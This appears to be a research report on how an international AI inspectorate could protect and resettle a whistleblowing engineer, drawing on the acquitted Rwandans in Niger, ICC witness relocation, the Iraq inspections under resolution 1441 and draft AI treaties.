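Turner (2026) writes in *The United Nations legacy of international criminal justice* that the Mechanism's registrar approached only 45 or 46 governments, less than a quarter of the UN's members, and held two or three meetings in four years. The UN has agreements with 22 states to imprison people its tribunals convicted, but only one agreement, with Niger, to resettle people who were acquitted or released. The registrar approached only six of those 22 states about the men.

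Turner also blames the Mechanism for shutting out the lawyers. The ten successful relocations took place while the tribunal and the Mechanism were cooperating with the lawyers. There have been none since 2018, when she says the cooperation ended. Several governments that had been willing in principle to take someone changed their minds after talks with the Mechanism, which has not explained why.

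The criticism seems largely fair, because a government can ignore a general appeal more easily than a request about one sick man with relatives in the country. But Turner is an advocate, and some of the registrar's reports have confidential annexes that might show more effort. The remaining 147 or so governments also knew about the problem from the Council's appeals and could have volunteered.

More letters might not have overcome Rwanda's opposition. In 2023 the registrar reported that African states were unlikely to accept the men without Rwanda's tacit approval. In 2024 a state appeared willing to take them, and they wanted to go, but the plan failed. Two of the men told the judge that Rwandan officials and others had portrayed the offer as an attempt to undermine Rwanda's security.

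States are more willing to take convicts than free people because a prisoner is under guard, the UN pays and the sentence eventually ends, while a free person may stay for life.

### Four men in Niamey and a divided Security Council

Four of the eight men were still alive in late June 2026, all in the house in Niamey, according to Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet. Tharcisse Muvunyi died in June 2023, Anatole Nsengiyumva in May 2024 and Protais Zigiranyirazo in August 2025. Britain accepted Muvunyi's remains, and France accepted those of the other two. Daily Maverick reported a fourth death in June 2026 without giving a name. Turner's article of 7 July mentions only the first three, perhaps because she wrote it earlier. Daily Maverick describes all four survivors as acquitted, but at most three can be, because two of the last five had served sentences.

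The men's future now also depends on whether the Mechanism continues to operate. Its mandate runs for two years at a time unless the Security Council decides otherwise (Security Council Report, *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). Russia wants a closing date and says that national authorities and other UN bodies could take over the remaining work. The Council was due to vote in late June 2026. Its members were still negotiating on 1 July (Security Council Report, *July 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026).

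Two days later Russia's foreign ministry declared that the Mechanism had ceased to exist, according to *Русија* (2026) from Sputnik Србија, the Serbian service of a Russian state outlet. Most other Council members disagreed. On 27 July, Latif's *Kraj Haga, sloboda za Mladića?* (2026) reported that Russia, with Chinese support, was still insisting on a closing date and that the Council might meet on 30 July. The list of July's meetings in Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) includes no resolution on the Mechanism.

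The Mechanism was still operating in October, when the General Assembly debated its work. India's delegate supported keeping its remaining functions, including witness protection, but wanted a "time-bound transition", according to IANS's *India backs UN mechanism set up to continue work of tribunals* (2026). The article mentions no Council decision on a closing date or on the men in Niamey. The men's payments will stop at the end of December, even if the Mechanism stays open, unless a judge or the Council intervenes.

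### How the ICC relocates witnesses

The ICC's rules let its registrar negotiate agreements with states to relocate threatened witnesses, victims and people in danger because of a witness's testimony. The court had roughly twenty such agreements by the end of the 2010s, when it had more than 120 member states. It has often asked for more, particularly from states near the witnesses' homes, where the witnesses might speak the language. It treats relocation as a last resort because a family that moves loses its work, friends and schools.

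An agreement usually lets the government decline a particular witness whom the court's registrar proposes. If the government accepts, it gives the witness legal status and access to services such as housing and health care. This initial promise is weaker than Niger's, but the government knows whom it is taking before it commits itself. Niger also knew the men's names, so individual consent cannot fully explain the difference.

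Some states are willing to take witnesses but cannot afford to. In 2010 the court set up a special fund, financed by voluntary contributions from states, to pay for relocations to these countries. A rich state that does not want to host witnesses can contribute to the fund instead.

The rules also allow the agreements to stay confidential, and the court does not publish witnesses' locations, so a hostile government may not know which state to threaten. In the Niger case, by contrast, the Mechanism announced the destination in the Security Council eight days after the men arrived, with Rwanda's ambassador present.

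Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot count how many placements fail. If a state expelled a witness, people outside the court might never hear of it. The ICC's record therefore looks better than Niger's, but it is impossible to say by how much.

The International Criminal Court has had more trouble finding states to admit the people it acquits. In January 2019 its judges acquitted Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Côte d'Ivoire, and Charles Blé Goudé, one of his ministers. Belgium, where Gbagbo had family, admitted him within weeks. Blé Goudé stayed in The Hague for more than three years. His government did not issue him a passport until 2022, and he went home that November.

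### A short stay before resettlement

UNHCR runs transit centres for refugees who are in urgent danger in the country they first fled to. Under a 2008 agreement with UNHCR and the International Organization for Migration, Romania lets them stay in a centre in Timișoara, normally for up to six months, while another country arranges to resettle them. The centre has room for about 200 people.

In September 2019, Rwanda agreed to a similar arrangement with UNHCR and the African Union for refugees and asylum seekers trapped in Libya. More than 2,000 people had arrived at its centre in Gashora by 2024, and most had moved on to countries such as Canada and Sweden. Those whom no other country accepts can go home voluntarily, return to a state that previously gave them asylum, or stay in Rwanda if the government agrees.

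A transit centre can work in a country that would be a poor choice for permanent asylum. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that asylum seekers whom Britain planned to send to Rwanda permanently would face a real risk of being returned to danger. UNHCR, which had given evidence about the faults in Rwanda's asylum system, continued to use the transit centre at Gashora, where it is closely involved in each case and most people expect to leave.

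Niger has hosted the same kind of programme. In November 2017 it began letting UNHCR fly in refugees from Libya, and by the end of 2021 it had received more than 3,000. It suspended the flights in early 2018 because other countries were resettling the refugees too slowly, and resumed them that spring after resettlement picked up. Niger was evidently willing to help people in danger when other governments shared the work and no home government was protesting.

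| Arrangement | What the host promises | Length of stay | Who pays | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niger agreement, 2021 | Permanent residence and identity documents | Indefinite | The Mechanism, at first for one year | Announced in the Security Council |
| ICC relocation agreements | Legal status for each witness the state accepts | Normally long term | The receiving state or the court's special fund | May be confidential |
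| Timișoara centre, Romania | Shelter before resettlement | Normally up to six months | Mostly UNHCR and its partners | Agreement public, residents mostly unknown |
| Gashora centre, Rwanda | Shelter before resettlement | Until the person has somewhere else to go | Mostly UNHCR and donors | Agreement public, residents mostly unknown |

A transit centre would have done little for the Rwandans, since no state was ready to resettle them. Their safe house in Arusha was also supposed to be temporary. A transit centre could work well for the engineer if C had agreed to admit the engineer but needed four months for security checks.

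### How far do acquitted genocide suspects resemble reporters?

Most governments would probably prefer the engineer to a man a UN tribunal had tried for genocide. Voters may see a reporter as brave, but an acquittal does not remove suspicion, and several of the men in Niger had not been acquitted. States that resettle refugees also screen out people they suspect of serious crimes, as the Dutch did with the Congolese witnesses who had testified in The Hague.

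A reporter is easier to hide than the Rwandans, who had been ministers and army officers and whose trials were public. If the inspectorate protects the engineer's identity from the start, people in C need never learn why the engineer moved there. The engineer is also likely to be younger and better able to find work than the Rwandans, who were between 60 and 84 when they reached Niger.

But the government may have broken its promise to the Rwandans for reasons that had little to do with their guilt. If Rwanda did put pressure on Niger, it would have done so because it regarded the men as enemies, and A would regard the engineer as one too. Rwanda is a small country, yet its displeasure apparently deterred much of Africa from taking the men in. A state that leads in AI could put more pressure on C by threatening its access to chips, loans or military support.

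Both groups also matter less to the organization over time. The tribunal had finished with the Rwandans when it acquitted or released them, and the inspectorate will have finished with the engineer once it has checked the evidence. After that, the organization has to weigh the cost of supporting them each year against its other spending.

### Which terms made the difference?

The Niger agreement already contained good promises on residence, papers and consultation, so stronger wording on those points would probably not have saved it. An arbitration clause would have removed Niger's argument that nobody had authority to judge the dispute. But an award probably would not have changed Niger's position, since a judge's orders and an appeal to the Security Council did not.

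Confidentiality might have helped more. Eight well-known men could not have stayed hidden in Niamey for long, but a few months of secrecy would have given them time to obtain permanent status before anyone objected. A placement of one unknown engineer might stay secret for years. The agreement should therefore let C and the inspectorate keep both the placement and the agreement secret.

The worst omission was a fallback in case Niger changed its mind. Once it did, Tanzania could say its promise had expired, and every other state could say it had promised nothing. The relocation agreement should name a second state that will admit the engineer if C withdraws, and B's duty to readmit the engineer should revive at the same time. Niger also took the men's permits while they were still there, so they could not have boarded a flight even to a country willing to admit them. C should therefore have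 to give several months' notice and leave the engineer's papers valid until the engineer has left.

An inspectorate could also copy the ICC's practice of using many states. The Mechanism sent all eight men to one country, so a single decision by Niger's government ended the plan for all of them. If it had placed them in four countries, Rwanda would have had to persuade four governments, and the men in the other countries could have kept their papers when one government gave way.

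Finally, somebody has to pay for the protection and respond to protected people after the organization has lost interest or closed. IRMCT's *President Gatti Santana briefs the UN Security Council* counts about 3,200 victims and witnesses whose protective measures the Mechanism still oversees, decades after the crimes. The engineer may need C's protection for forty years, longer than the Rwanda tribunal and the Mechanism have existed between them. The inspectorate's founders should therefore put money for each relocated person into a separate fund and name the body that will take over the inspectorate's duties.

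## What powers have disarmament inspectors had to move informants abroad?

In November 2002 the UN Security Council expressly empowered weapons inspectors in Iraq to take informants out of the country. They had not used this power when war began four months later. It covered travel but not residence, so a similar power would get the engineer to state B for an interview but would not let the engineer live there. The treaties under which today's inspectorates work offer even less. Two draft texts promise asylum, but neither has ever bound a government.

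### The interview clause in resolution 1441

By the autumn of 2002 the United States was threatening to invade Iraq, which it accused of hiding weapons of mass destruction. The IAEA, led by Mohamed ElBaradei, was responsible for looking for a nuclear programme. UNMOVIC, a UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, covered chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. A 1999 resolution already obliged Iraq to let UNMOVIC interview its officials, but few Iraqis would speak freely inside Iraq, where the government tortured and killed people for disloyalty.

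On 8 November the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441. Paragraph 5 required Iraq to give the inspectors private access to anyone they wished to interview, in the "mode or location" of their choice. The inspectors could hold interviews inside or outside Iraq, help interviewees and their family members to travel abroad, and exclude Iraqi observers.

The final text gave the inspectors more discretion than Washington had proposed. The American draft provided that interviews "shall occur" without Iraqi observers, as quoted in a letter to senators from the Institute for Science and International Security (2002), a Washington research group. The Council changed "shall" to "may", so inspectors could accept an observer when an interviewee asked for one, as often happened.

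Paragraph 5 was a binding decision, so Iraq had to let people leave, but the Council did not require any other country to admit them. In paragraph 10 it only requested other states to support the inspectors, for example by suggesting people to interview, and it did not mention visas. The Council also forbade Iraq to threaten UN and IAEA personnel, but did not extend this protection to interviewees or to relatives who stayed behind. The resolution created no travel document, so a scientist would have needed an Iraqi passport or a foreign government willing to admit them without one.

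### Why Blix and ElBaradei hesitated

President George W. Bush had demanded in October that Iraq let witnesses leave with their families, so that they would be beyond Saddam Hussein's reach. Nadis reported in *Spiriting away scientists* that in December the Bush administration asked UNMOVIC to aggressively seek defections. The administration believed that well-placed defectors were the key to finding hidden weapons, and it had persuaded two Iraqi diplomats in New York to defect in 2001. Some American officials wanted to remove unwilling experts by force.

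Blix replied that his team would not abduct anybody and was "not serving as a defection agency". He also complained that the Americans had not explained how the UN should choose the scientists and their relatives or get them out. Just asking a scientist in Baghdad whether he wanted to leave could put him in danger.

ElBaradei was more open to the idea. In mid-December he told reporters in Vienna that the IAEA would "not hesitate to use that authority" if it needed to, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. But on 24 December the IAEA (2002) reported that it had not yet used it. It still had to settle whether the scientists would consent, what would happen to their families, and who would provide protection and asylum. ElBaradei wanted assurances that anyone he took out could get asylum or go home safely.

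He was right to insist on this. Suppose inspectors had flown a scientist to Cyprus, where UNMOVIC had an office, and questioned him for two days. If no country had then given him a visa, he would have had to return to Baghdad, where the security services would have wanted to know what he had said. The resolution also did not define "family members". A man who took his wife and children abroad might still have had parents and brothers in Iraq whom the government could arrest.

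Blix may have had another reason for caution. Under paragraph 4, a failure by Iraq to cooperate could count as a further "material breach", and the United States was looking for grounds for war. If several frightened scientists had refused to leave, it would have been hard to tell whether they or their government had made the decision, and the United States would probably have blamed the government.

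### What did the Iraqi scientists say?

Abdel Nour, who had worked on Iraq's earlier nuclear programme, was one of the first scientists to describe an interview publicly. In Dawn's *UN starts questioning Iraqi scientists*, he said he had asked for an official from the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi body that dealt with the inspectors, to sit in. The official came, and the meeting lasted more than an hour. He said nobody had suggested an interview abroad, and added, "We have nothing to hide in Iraq."

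In January 2003 Iraq effectively ruled out interviews abroad, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003). The directorate's head, Hossam Mohammed Amin, presented this as the scientists' own choice and said he knew of nobody who was ready to go, though any scientist who was ready would have had to tell the government.

Even private interviews in Baghdad were hard to arrange. UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* reported that month that UNMOVIC had asked 13 Iraqis for private interviews but had not held any. One man arrived at a hotel with an Iraqi official and insisted that the official stay as a witness. Iraq then promised to encourage people to speak alone, and eventually some did. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews as inspections press forward* describes a senior scientist who answered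 questions for about four hours without an Iraqi witness.

UNMOVIC held 14 of the 54 private interviews it requested between January and March, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The IAEA interviewed 17 people at places it chose. They at first refused to come without an observer, but later agreed to come alone if the conversation was taped, presumably so they could prove to their government what they had said. Only two agreed to a private, untaped interview.

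On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that it was difficult to rule out undue influence inside Iraq, and that he intended to request interviews abroad shortly. The IAEA had also worked out practical arrangements for such interviews. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March, before anyone had gone abroad for an interview, and the invasion began two days later.

The scientists' silence does not prove that they were hiding something, since American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the war. Abdel Nour may have been telling the truth. At least one scientist, however, did have something to hide. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's work on uranium centrifuges before 1991, had buried documents and centrifuge parts in his garden. He handed them to the Americans in June 2003, after Saddam's government had fallen, and the United States later let him and his family settle there.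 The documents and parts came from an old programme, but they were the kind of evidence the inspectors had wanted to see.

### Who would have given the scientists a home?

The interview clause did not oblige any country to admit Iraqi weapons scientists. Seeing this gap before the Council adopted the clause, Senators Joseph Biden and Arlen Specter introduced a bill on 8 October 2002 to admit the scientists to the United States. The Senate approved it by voice vote just before adjourning for the year, according to Fox News' *Bill gives Iraq scientists safe haven*, but the House of Representatives did not pass it, and the senators had to start again in January.

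The U.S. Senate's *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* would have admitted up to 500 scientists, engineers and technicians, not counting their relatives, who could include parents and adult children. Applicants had to have critical and reliable information about an Iraqi weapons programme, give it to the American government, and be in danger as a result. The bill also mentioned willingness to talk to UN or IAEA inspectors, but the inspectors had no say in who got a visa, which the Attorney General would decide in his "unreviewable discretion".

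The bill would have given a scientist permanent residence only later, and only if the Attorney General chose to grant it, although The Scientist's *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists* described the bill as a grant of permanent residence. Until then, he would have had to report his whereabouts and give up most rights to contest removal. He could still have argued that he would face persecution or torture if the United States sent him back, so the bill preserved the core of non-refoulement but little other protection. An engineer who moved to C on these terms would depend on a single official for permanent residence.

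The Senate passed the bill on 20 March 2003, after the inspectors had left Iraq and the war had begun. According to LegiList, a legislation tracker, the bill's last step was referral to a House subcommittee on immigration. Even if Congress had acted in time, the bill would have given ElBaradei only half of what he wanted, because it did not ensure that a scientist could go home safely.

The bill could also have tempted people to lie, because officials might not have counted a scientist's truthful statement that the weapons programmes had ended as critical information. In 1999 Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer seeking asylum in Germany, told German intelligence about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used his story to argue for war. UNMOVIC inspectors visited a site he had described in February 2003 and found nothing to support it, and in 2011 he admitted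 that he had made the story up. He said his aim was to bring down Saddam, so the hope of asylum may not have been his main motive. Still, an inspectorate would be wise to protect anyone who reports in good faith, so that their safety does not depend on whether inspectors find a violation.

An interview is much simpler when a state has already taken the informant in, as an earlier case shows. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, where King Hussein gave him refuge, so the UN inspectors needed no power to move him. Their head, Rolf Ekéus, flew to Amman and questioned him there. Kamel went back to Iraq in February 1996 after a promise of pardon, and members of his clan killed him within days.

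### What can the IAEA and the OPCW do for an informant today?

Resolution 1441 gave the inspectors these powers only in Iraq. The IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, gives inspectors access to people whose jobs involve nuclear material or facilities under IAEA supervision. But most inspections take place under separate agreements with each state, and the standard agreement concentrates on material, records and sites. Neither that agreement nor the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model for wider inspections, gives the IAEA a general right to interview people in private or take them abroad. The Protocol requires states to issue visas promptly only to inspectors.

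The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts interviews more tightly. OPCW inspectors may question a facility's staff only with representatives of the inspected state present, and the state may object to questions it considers irrelevant. An engineer at a hidden plant could hardly tell inspectors about it under those conditions.

The inspectors have more freedom when they investigate an alleged chemical attack, because the Convention then lets them interview victims and eyewitnesses. After the attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the OPCW judged the town too dangerous to visit and met witnesses in a neighbouring country. The investigators kept the witnesses' names out of their report. They relied on that country to let people in, and the OPCW did not promise anyone a home there. Witnesses can travel much more easily when their evidence suits a powerful government, as when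 Russia brought a group of Syrians to The Hague in April 2018 to deny that a chemical attack had taken place in Douma.

Confidentiality rules give an informant some protection, although their drafters were mainly thinking of states and companies. The Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to guard commercial, technological and industrial secrets "and other confidential information", which could reasonably include a source's name. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's Director-General can treat information as confidential if disclosing it could damage the way the Convention works. An informant's name should qualify, because exposing it would deter others from coming forward.

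Keeping the engineer's name secret may not be enough, because if inspectors ask A about a document that only five people have seen, A can work out who the source is without a leak. The engineer would then have to leave, and neither organization's treaties would oblige a member state to take the engineer in. The IAEA could invite the engineer to Vienna, and the OPCW could consult the engineer as an expert in The Hague, but both options depend on the headquarters agreements and last only as long as the work. Otherwise, the head of either organization could only ask a friendly government to admit the engineer as a favour.

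### Clark and Sohn's rewards and asylum

*World Peace Through World Law* (1958), by the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, proposed rewriting the UN Charter to abolish national armies and create a UN Inspection Service to check that states had disarmed. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993) quotes the proposal's two clauses on informants. Anyone who knew of a violation would have to report it immediately to the Inspection Service, and no nation could penalize them for it, directly or indirectly. The General Assembly would have to make regulations on rewards for informants and on "the provision of asylum to them and their families".

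This plan requires the Assembly to make rules. Its clauses do not oblige any state to admit an informant or let the Inspection Service grant asylum itself. They would have had more force than such wording would have today, because Clark and Sohn also wanted to let the Assembly pass binding laws on disarmament, and it could have required every member to accept informants. But an informant who came forward before the Assembly had agreed on these rules would have had no country to go to. The clauses also do not mention travel documents.

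The physicist Leo Szilard imagined a more direct arrangement in his 1961 story *The Voice of the Dolphins*, in which an informant could walk into an international office with his family, make a statement and receive asylum. Szilard also suggested that the accused government pay the informant a tax-free reward of a million dollars, returnable if the information proved wrong. Rotblat doubted that large rewards were wise because they might encourage false reports. He was willing to have informants' expenses paid, which would be considerable for someone in the engineer's position.

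In *Arms Control Procedure*, Portnoy (1971) found it hard to imagine how anyone could deliver a reward, or protect an informant's right to travel, if the informant's own government was hostile. This objection fits Iraq well. An office like Szilard's would be easy to watch, and a family that had received asylum there would still have to get to the airport. Portnoy preferred that people send reports by ordinary post, while the international authority posted test letters to check whether governments were intercepting mail. This might get the information out, but it would not move the informant abroad.

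Governments can also support such plans without meaning to carry them out. Portnoy recalls that in 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would let the whole population report violations to an international agency. Khrushchev said he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time, but he did not offer to change the rule that Soviet citizens needed their government's permission to leave the country.

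### The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention

A group of lawyers, scientists and doctors later included asylum in a complete draft treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. They published an updated version in the International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms' *Securing our Survival (SOS)* (2007), and the United Nations circulated the text at the request of Costa Rica and Malaysia. The text is not a UN proposal, and states have never negotiated on it as a draft treaty.

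The Model Convention would create an agency to verify disarmament and require everyone to report violations to it, even if secrecy laws or an employment contract forbade this. States could not arrest or prosecute people for giving the agency information, and employers could not discriminate against them. If a national authority ruled against someone because of a report, that person could appeal to the agency, whose decision would be final. Under a state's ordinary law, the engineer might have to wait years for a court to decide whether copying the files was justified.

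Paragraph 11 of the section on individuals entitles anyone who reports a violation to the agency to protection "by the Agency and by all States Parties". This includes a right of asylum in all other member states if the person is in danger where they permanently or temporarily live. The agency and the states share the duty to protect, but only states would have to grant asylum. For example, an engineer who had fled from state A to state B and was no longer safe there could claim asylum in state C.

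This promise is much stronger than the interview clause for Iraq, but a reluctant government could exploit its gaps. It does not mention relatives. It covers people who report "a violation", whereas other paragraphs cover people who report a suspected one, so C could argue that it owes nothing until the agency has confirmed the report. It also gives every member state the same duty without specifying which should act first, so each government could suggest that the engineer try another, much as governments did with the Rwandans in Arusha.

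The draft requires states to give inspectors multiple-entry visas, but it does not provide travel documents for reporters. It also does not expressly oblige A to let the engineer leave. The engineer could argue that A's duty to respect a reporter's civil rights covers the right to leave one's country, but human rights law lets states restrict that right on national security grounds, and A would certainly claim such grounds.

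The drafters put two related provisions in square brackets to show that the wording was not settled. One would let the agency's Executive Council pay people who provide important information. The other would keep reports confidential until the authorities brought formal charges, unless an investigation required disclosure. The engineer would need secrecy for much longer, because A might be most eager to find the source after charges made the affair public.

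| Text | Who arranges travel? | Who provides a home? | Are relatives included? | Is there a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1441 | The inspectors, if they choose | Nobody | For travel only | No |
| US Senate bill of 2003, never law | Not covered | The United States, at the Attorney General's discretion | Yes, at the Attorney General's discretion | No |
| Clark and Sohn's clauses | Not covered | Left to General Assembly regulations | Yes | Left to General Assembly regulations |
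| Model Nuclear Weapons Convention | Not covered | All other member states | Not mentioned | The Executive Council may pay one, in a bracketed clause |

None of these texts would let the inspectors issue a passport or a residence permit. The texts were meant to get people out of one state and into another, and any that cover residence leave it to governments or to future rules.

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons does not protect people who report violations. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, so the governments that agreed to the text left out this protection even though they had no nuclear arsenals to hide.

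## What could an AI inspectorate provide, and what would it still need from states?

An AI inspectorate could receive the engineer's report, keep the engineer's name secret, vouch for the engineer to governments and help pay the rent. States would still have to let the engineer leave, issue the papers and provide a home. The most detailed draft of an AI treaty divides the work in much the same way, but it has several gaps that a reluctant government could exploit.

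### No AI inspectorate exists yet

As of early December 2026, no international body has the power to inspect AI projects. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body with its seat in Shanghai. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the organization aims to promote cooperation and global governance (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial*, 2026). The ministry's account does not mention inspections.

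Governments disagree about whether to strengthen international oversight of AI. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The same month President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

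The United States and China have taken two smaller steps together, neither of which involves inspectors. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, though neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

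### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. It thinks superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Four of its researchers drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), that would ban the largest training runs and some kinds of AI research. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate verification, alongside separate American and Chinese efforts.

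Article X protects anyone who, in good faith, gives the coalition or one of its member states credible information about a violation, including a planned one. It covers employees, suppliers and officials, along with their relatives and close associates. Members may not retaliate by prosecuting these people, cancelling their visas or restricting their movement, and contracts that forbid them to report are void. Members also "offer asylum or humanitarian protection" to people who report and their families, coordinate secure transit, and provide safe-conduct travel documents, which the technical body has no role in issuing.

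This would help the engineer more than the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention would, because it covers the family and does not depend on inspectors confirming the report. It also bans restrictions on movement, which the engineer could cite against A at the airport.

The draft's promise of asylum still has gaps. A safe-conduct is normally one state's promise to let the holder pass, and the draft does not require other members to honour it or any state to take the holder back. "Humanitarian protection" could mean a one-year permit. Every member has the same duty to offer asylum, so each can wait for another to act. Nobody is assigned to decide whether information is credible, so C could decide that the engineer's is not.

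An earlier form of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its clauses on reporters are almost identical, but the institutions around them differ.

| | Draft on the book's website | Agreement of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who coordinates the checks | An International Superintelligence Agency | A Coalition Technical Body |
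| Governing council | 15 states with one vote each | The United States and China at first, acting by consensus |
| Duty to reporters | Members "shall offer" asylum and provide documents | Members "offer" asylum and provide documents |
| Who interviews researchers | The agency | The United States and China, possibly with the home state overseeing |
| Approval of a short-notice inspection | A majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
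| American and Chinese access to information | No special right | Everything the technical body receives or generates |

The missing "shall" probably matters least, since the whole agreement is in the present tense and a court would likely read both versions as imposing duties. The other changes may make the text easier for the United States and China to accept, but they put a reporter from either country at greater risk.

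Suppose A is one of those two powers and the engineer writes to the technical body. Article X requires the body to protect the engineer's identity. But under another paragraph of the same article, the body gives the United States and China all the information it receives and "does not filter or withhold information" from them. The engineer's lawyer could argue that the specific rule on identities prevails, or that a name is not information about compliance, but the engineer would risk prison if the argument failed. One sentence exempting reporters' identities could fix the problem. Without it, the engineer would do better to report to a member state other than A, which the draft also allows.

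Mistreating a reporter violates the agreement, and the council can respond by requiring extra monitoring, calling for sanctions or making the offender give up AI hardware. A second problem is that A can block the finding that it mistreated the engineer if it holds one of the council's two seats and decisions need consensus. In the website's version of the council, A would have one of fifteen votes.

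The website draft suggests monitoring the whereabouts of researchers who have worked on restricted topics, while the later agreement suggests monitoring only their employment. The draft is worse for reporters in this respect, because records of whereabouts would show that the engineer had disappeared, and perhaps where they had gone.

The drafters do not present either text as finished, and they write on the website that they are not well versed in international law. Scher and colleagues also concede in their notes that the Refugee Convention may need an amendment or a supplementary agreement before reporting on AI clearly counts as a ground for asylum. A clause in the AI treaty would be much easier to negotiate than an amendment to a convention that well over 100 states have joined.

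Politics is the larger obstacle. When the agreement appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will for it did not exist. In its *Summary*, MIRI expects the United States and China to begin with joint commitments and secure channels between officials, and to negotiate verifiable limits only later. The incident channel the two countries agreed to in September would fit an early stage of that plan.

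### What other AI proposals offer reporters

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes, with protections such as asylum guarantees, as highly feasible within a year. That is plausible for a secure reporting channel but optimistic for asylum, because some parliaments would have to change their immigration laws and might not do so. The US Senate's immigration bill for Iraqi weapons scientists, for example, never became law.

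Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts whistleblowers first among eight measures against secret projects, partly because inspectors may not be able to detect a small project from its hardware. Scher cites research which found that developers had needed fewer than eight high-end chips for about half of the new methods in two leading models, and knows of no way to detect every cluster of that size. Insiders may therefore be the best remaining source of information. Scher suggests asylum guarantees that extend to a whistleblower's family, but does not discuss which state would take them in.

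There may also be fewer insiders in future. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A hidden project might then employ a dozen people, and A could quickly work out which of them had talked.

Some plans for an AI inspectorate make no provision for people who report violations. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) studies 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and recommends a purpose-built AI inspectorate that would rely on data about electricity, chips and cloud computing, with on-site inspections as a backup. An inspectorate on this model would still receive tips but would have nothing to offer the people who sent them.

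### Six ways to divide the work

The founders of an inspectorate could choose among at least six arrangements, which are set out here roughly in order of how much they ask of states. The least demanding is a certificate from the inspectorate that members must honour:

> *Each party shall accept the inspectorate's certificate as proof of identity, and shall consult the inspectorate before detaining or removing the holder.*

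The certificate is most likely to fail when an officer has never seen one, or when the officer's minister has told the police to ignore it, as happened to refugees with UN cards in India. Most governments could probably accept the certificate because it gives no right to enter.

A state could also issue the travel document, with the inspectorate vouching for the applicant:

> *At the inspectorate's request, a party shall within seven days issue a reporter with a travel document valid for two years, including for return to that party's territory.*

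The main danger would be delay, because an official under pressure from A could keep asking for more documents, such as birth certificates. The treaty should therefore let the inspectorate's identity check replace papers that only A could supply. Many states already print a document for foreigners who cannot get a passport from home. If the issuing state used the same document for reporters, its cover would not identify the engineer as one.

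The host state could promise more than the few weeks that an interview takes:

> *The host state shall admit reporters and their families, and let them live and work there until another state gives them a permanent home.*

This would probably fail slowly. If no other state came forward, B's officials would start finding reasons not to admit the next reporter.

Receiving states could reduce that risk by pledging places before anyone needs them:

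> *On joining, each party shall pledge permanent places for reporters, and shall fill them at the inspectorate's proposal unless it gives reasons why a person endangers its security.*

The United States has set aside places for people before knowing who they would be. Scher and colleagues' notes cite a 1949 law that allowed the admission of up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. An inspectorate would need far fewer places. If thirty states pledged two each, the inspectorate could probably house every reporter for years.

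In both American cases, however, the United States was choosing people it wanted. A pledge is most likely to fail because a government promises two places and then raises a security objection to every candidate. Requiring the government to give written reasons would not stop this, but it would let the inspectorate see the pattern.

A transit centre asks for two promises at once, because it works only if people leave it:

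> *The centre's host shall admit any reporter the inspectorate sends, for up to six months, and the other parties shall resettle that person within that time.*

If the other parties were slow, the centre would become another safe house like the one in Arusha. It would also put several reporters at one address, where they would learn each other's names. A rented flat would be better for a single engineer, and a centre makes sense only if a whole research team flees with its families.

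Documents in the inspectorate's own name ask the most, because states would have to rely on someone else's identity checks and readmit people they had not chosen:

> *Each party shall accept the inspectorate's travel document as it accepts a passport, and the parties listed in the annex shall readmit its holders while it is valid.*

The annex is the weak point because few states may agree to be listed in it. Far fewer governments promised to readmit Namibians than accepted their UN documents.

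| Arrangement | Proof of identity | Travel document | Entry | Residence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate's certificate | Yes | No | No | No |
| State-issued document | Yes | Yes | To the issuing state | No |
| Stay in the host state | If the host issues a card | No | To the host state | Temporary |
| Pledged places | From the receiving state | From the receiving state, after arrival | To the receiving state | Permanent |
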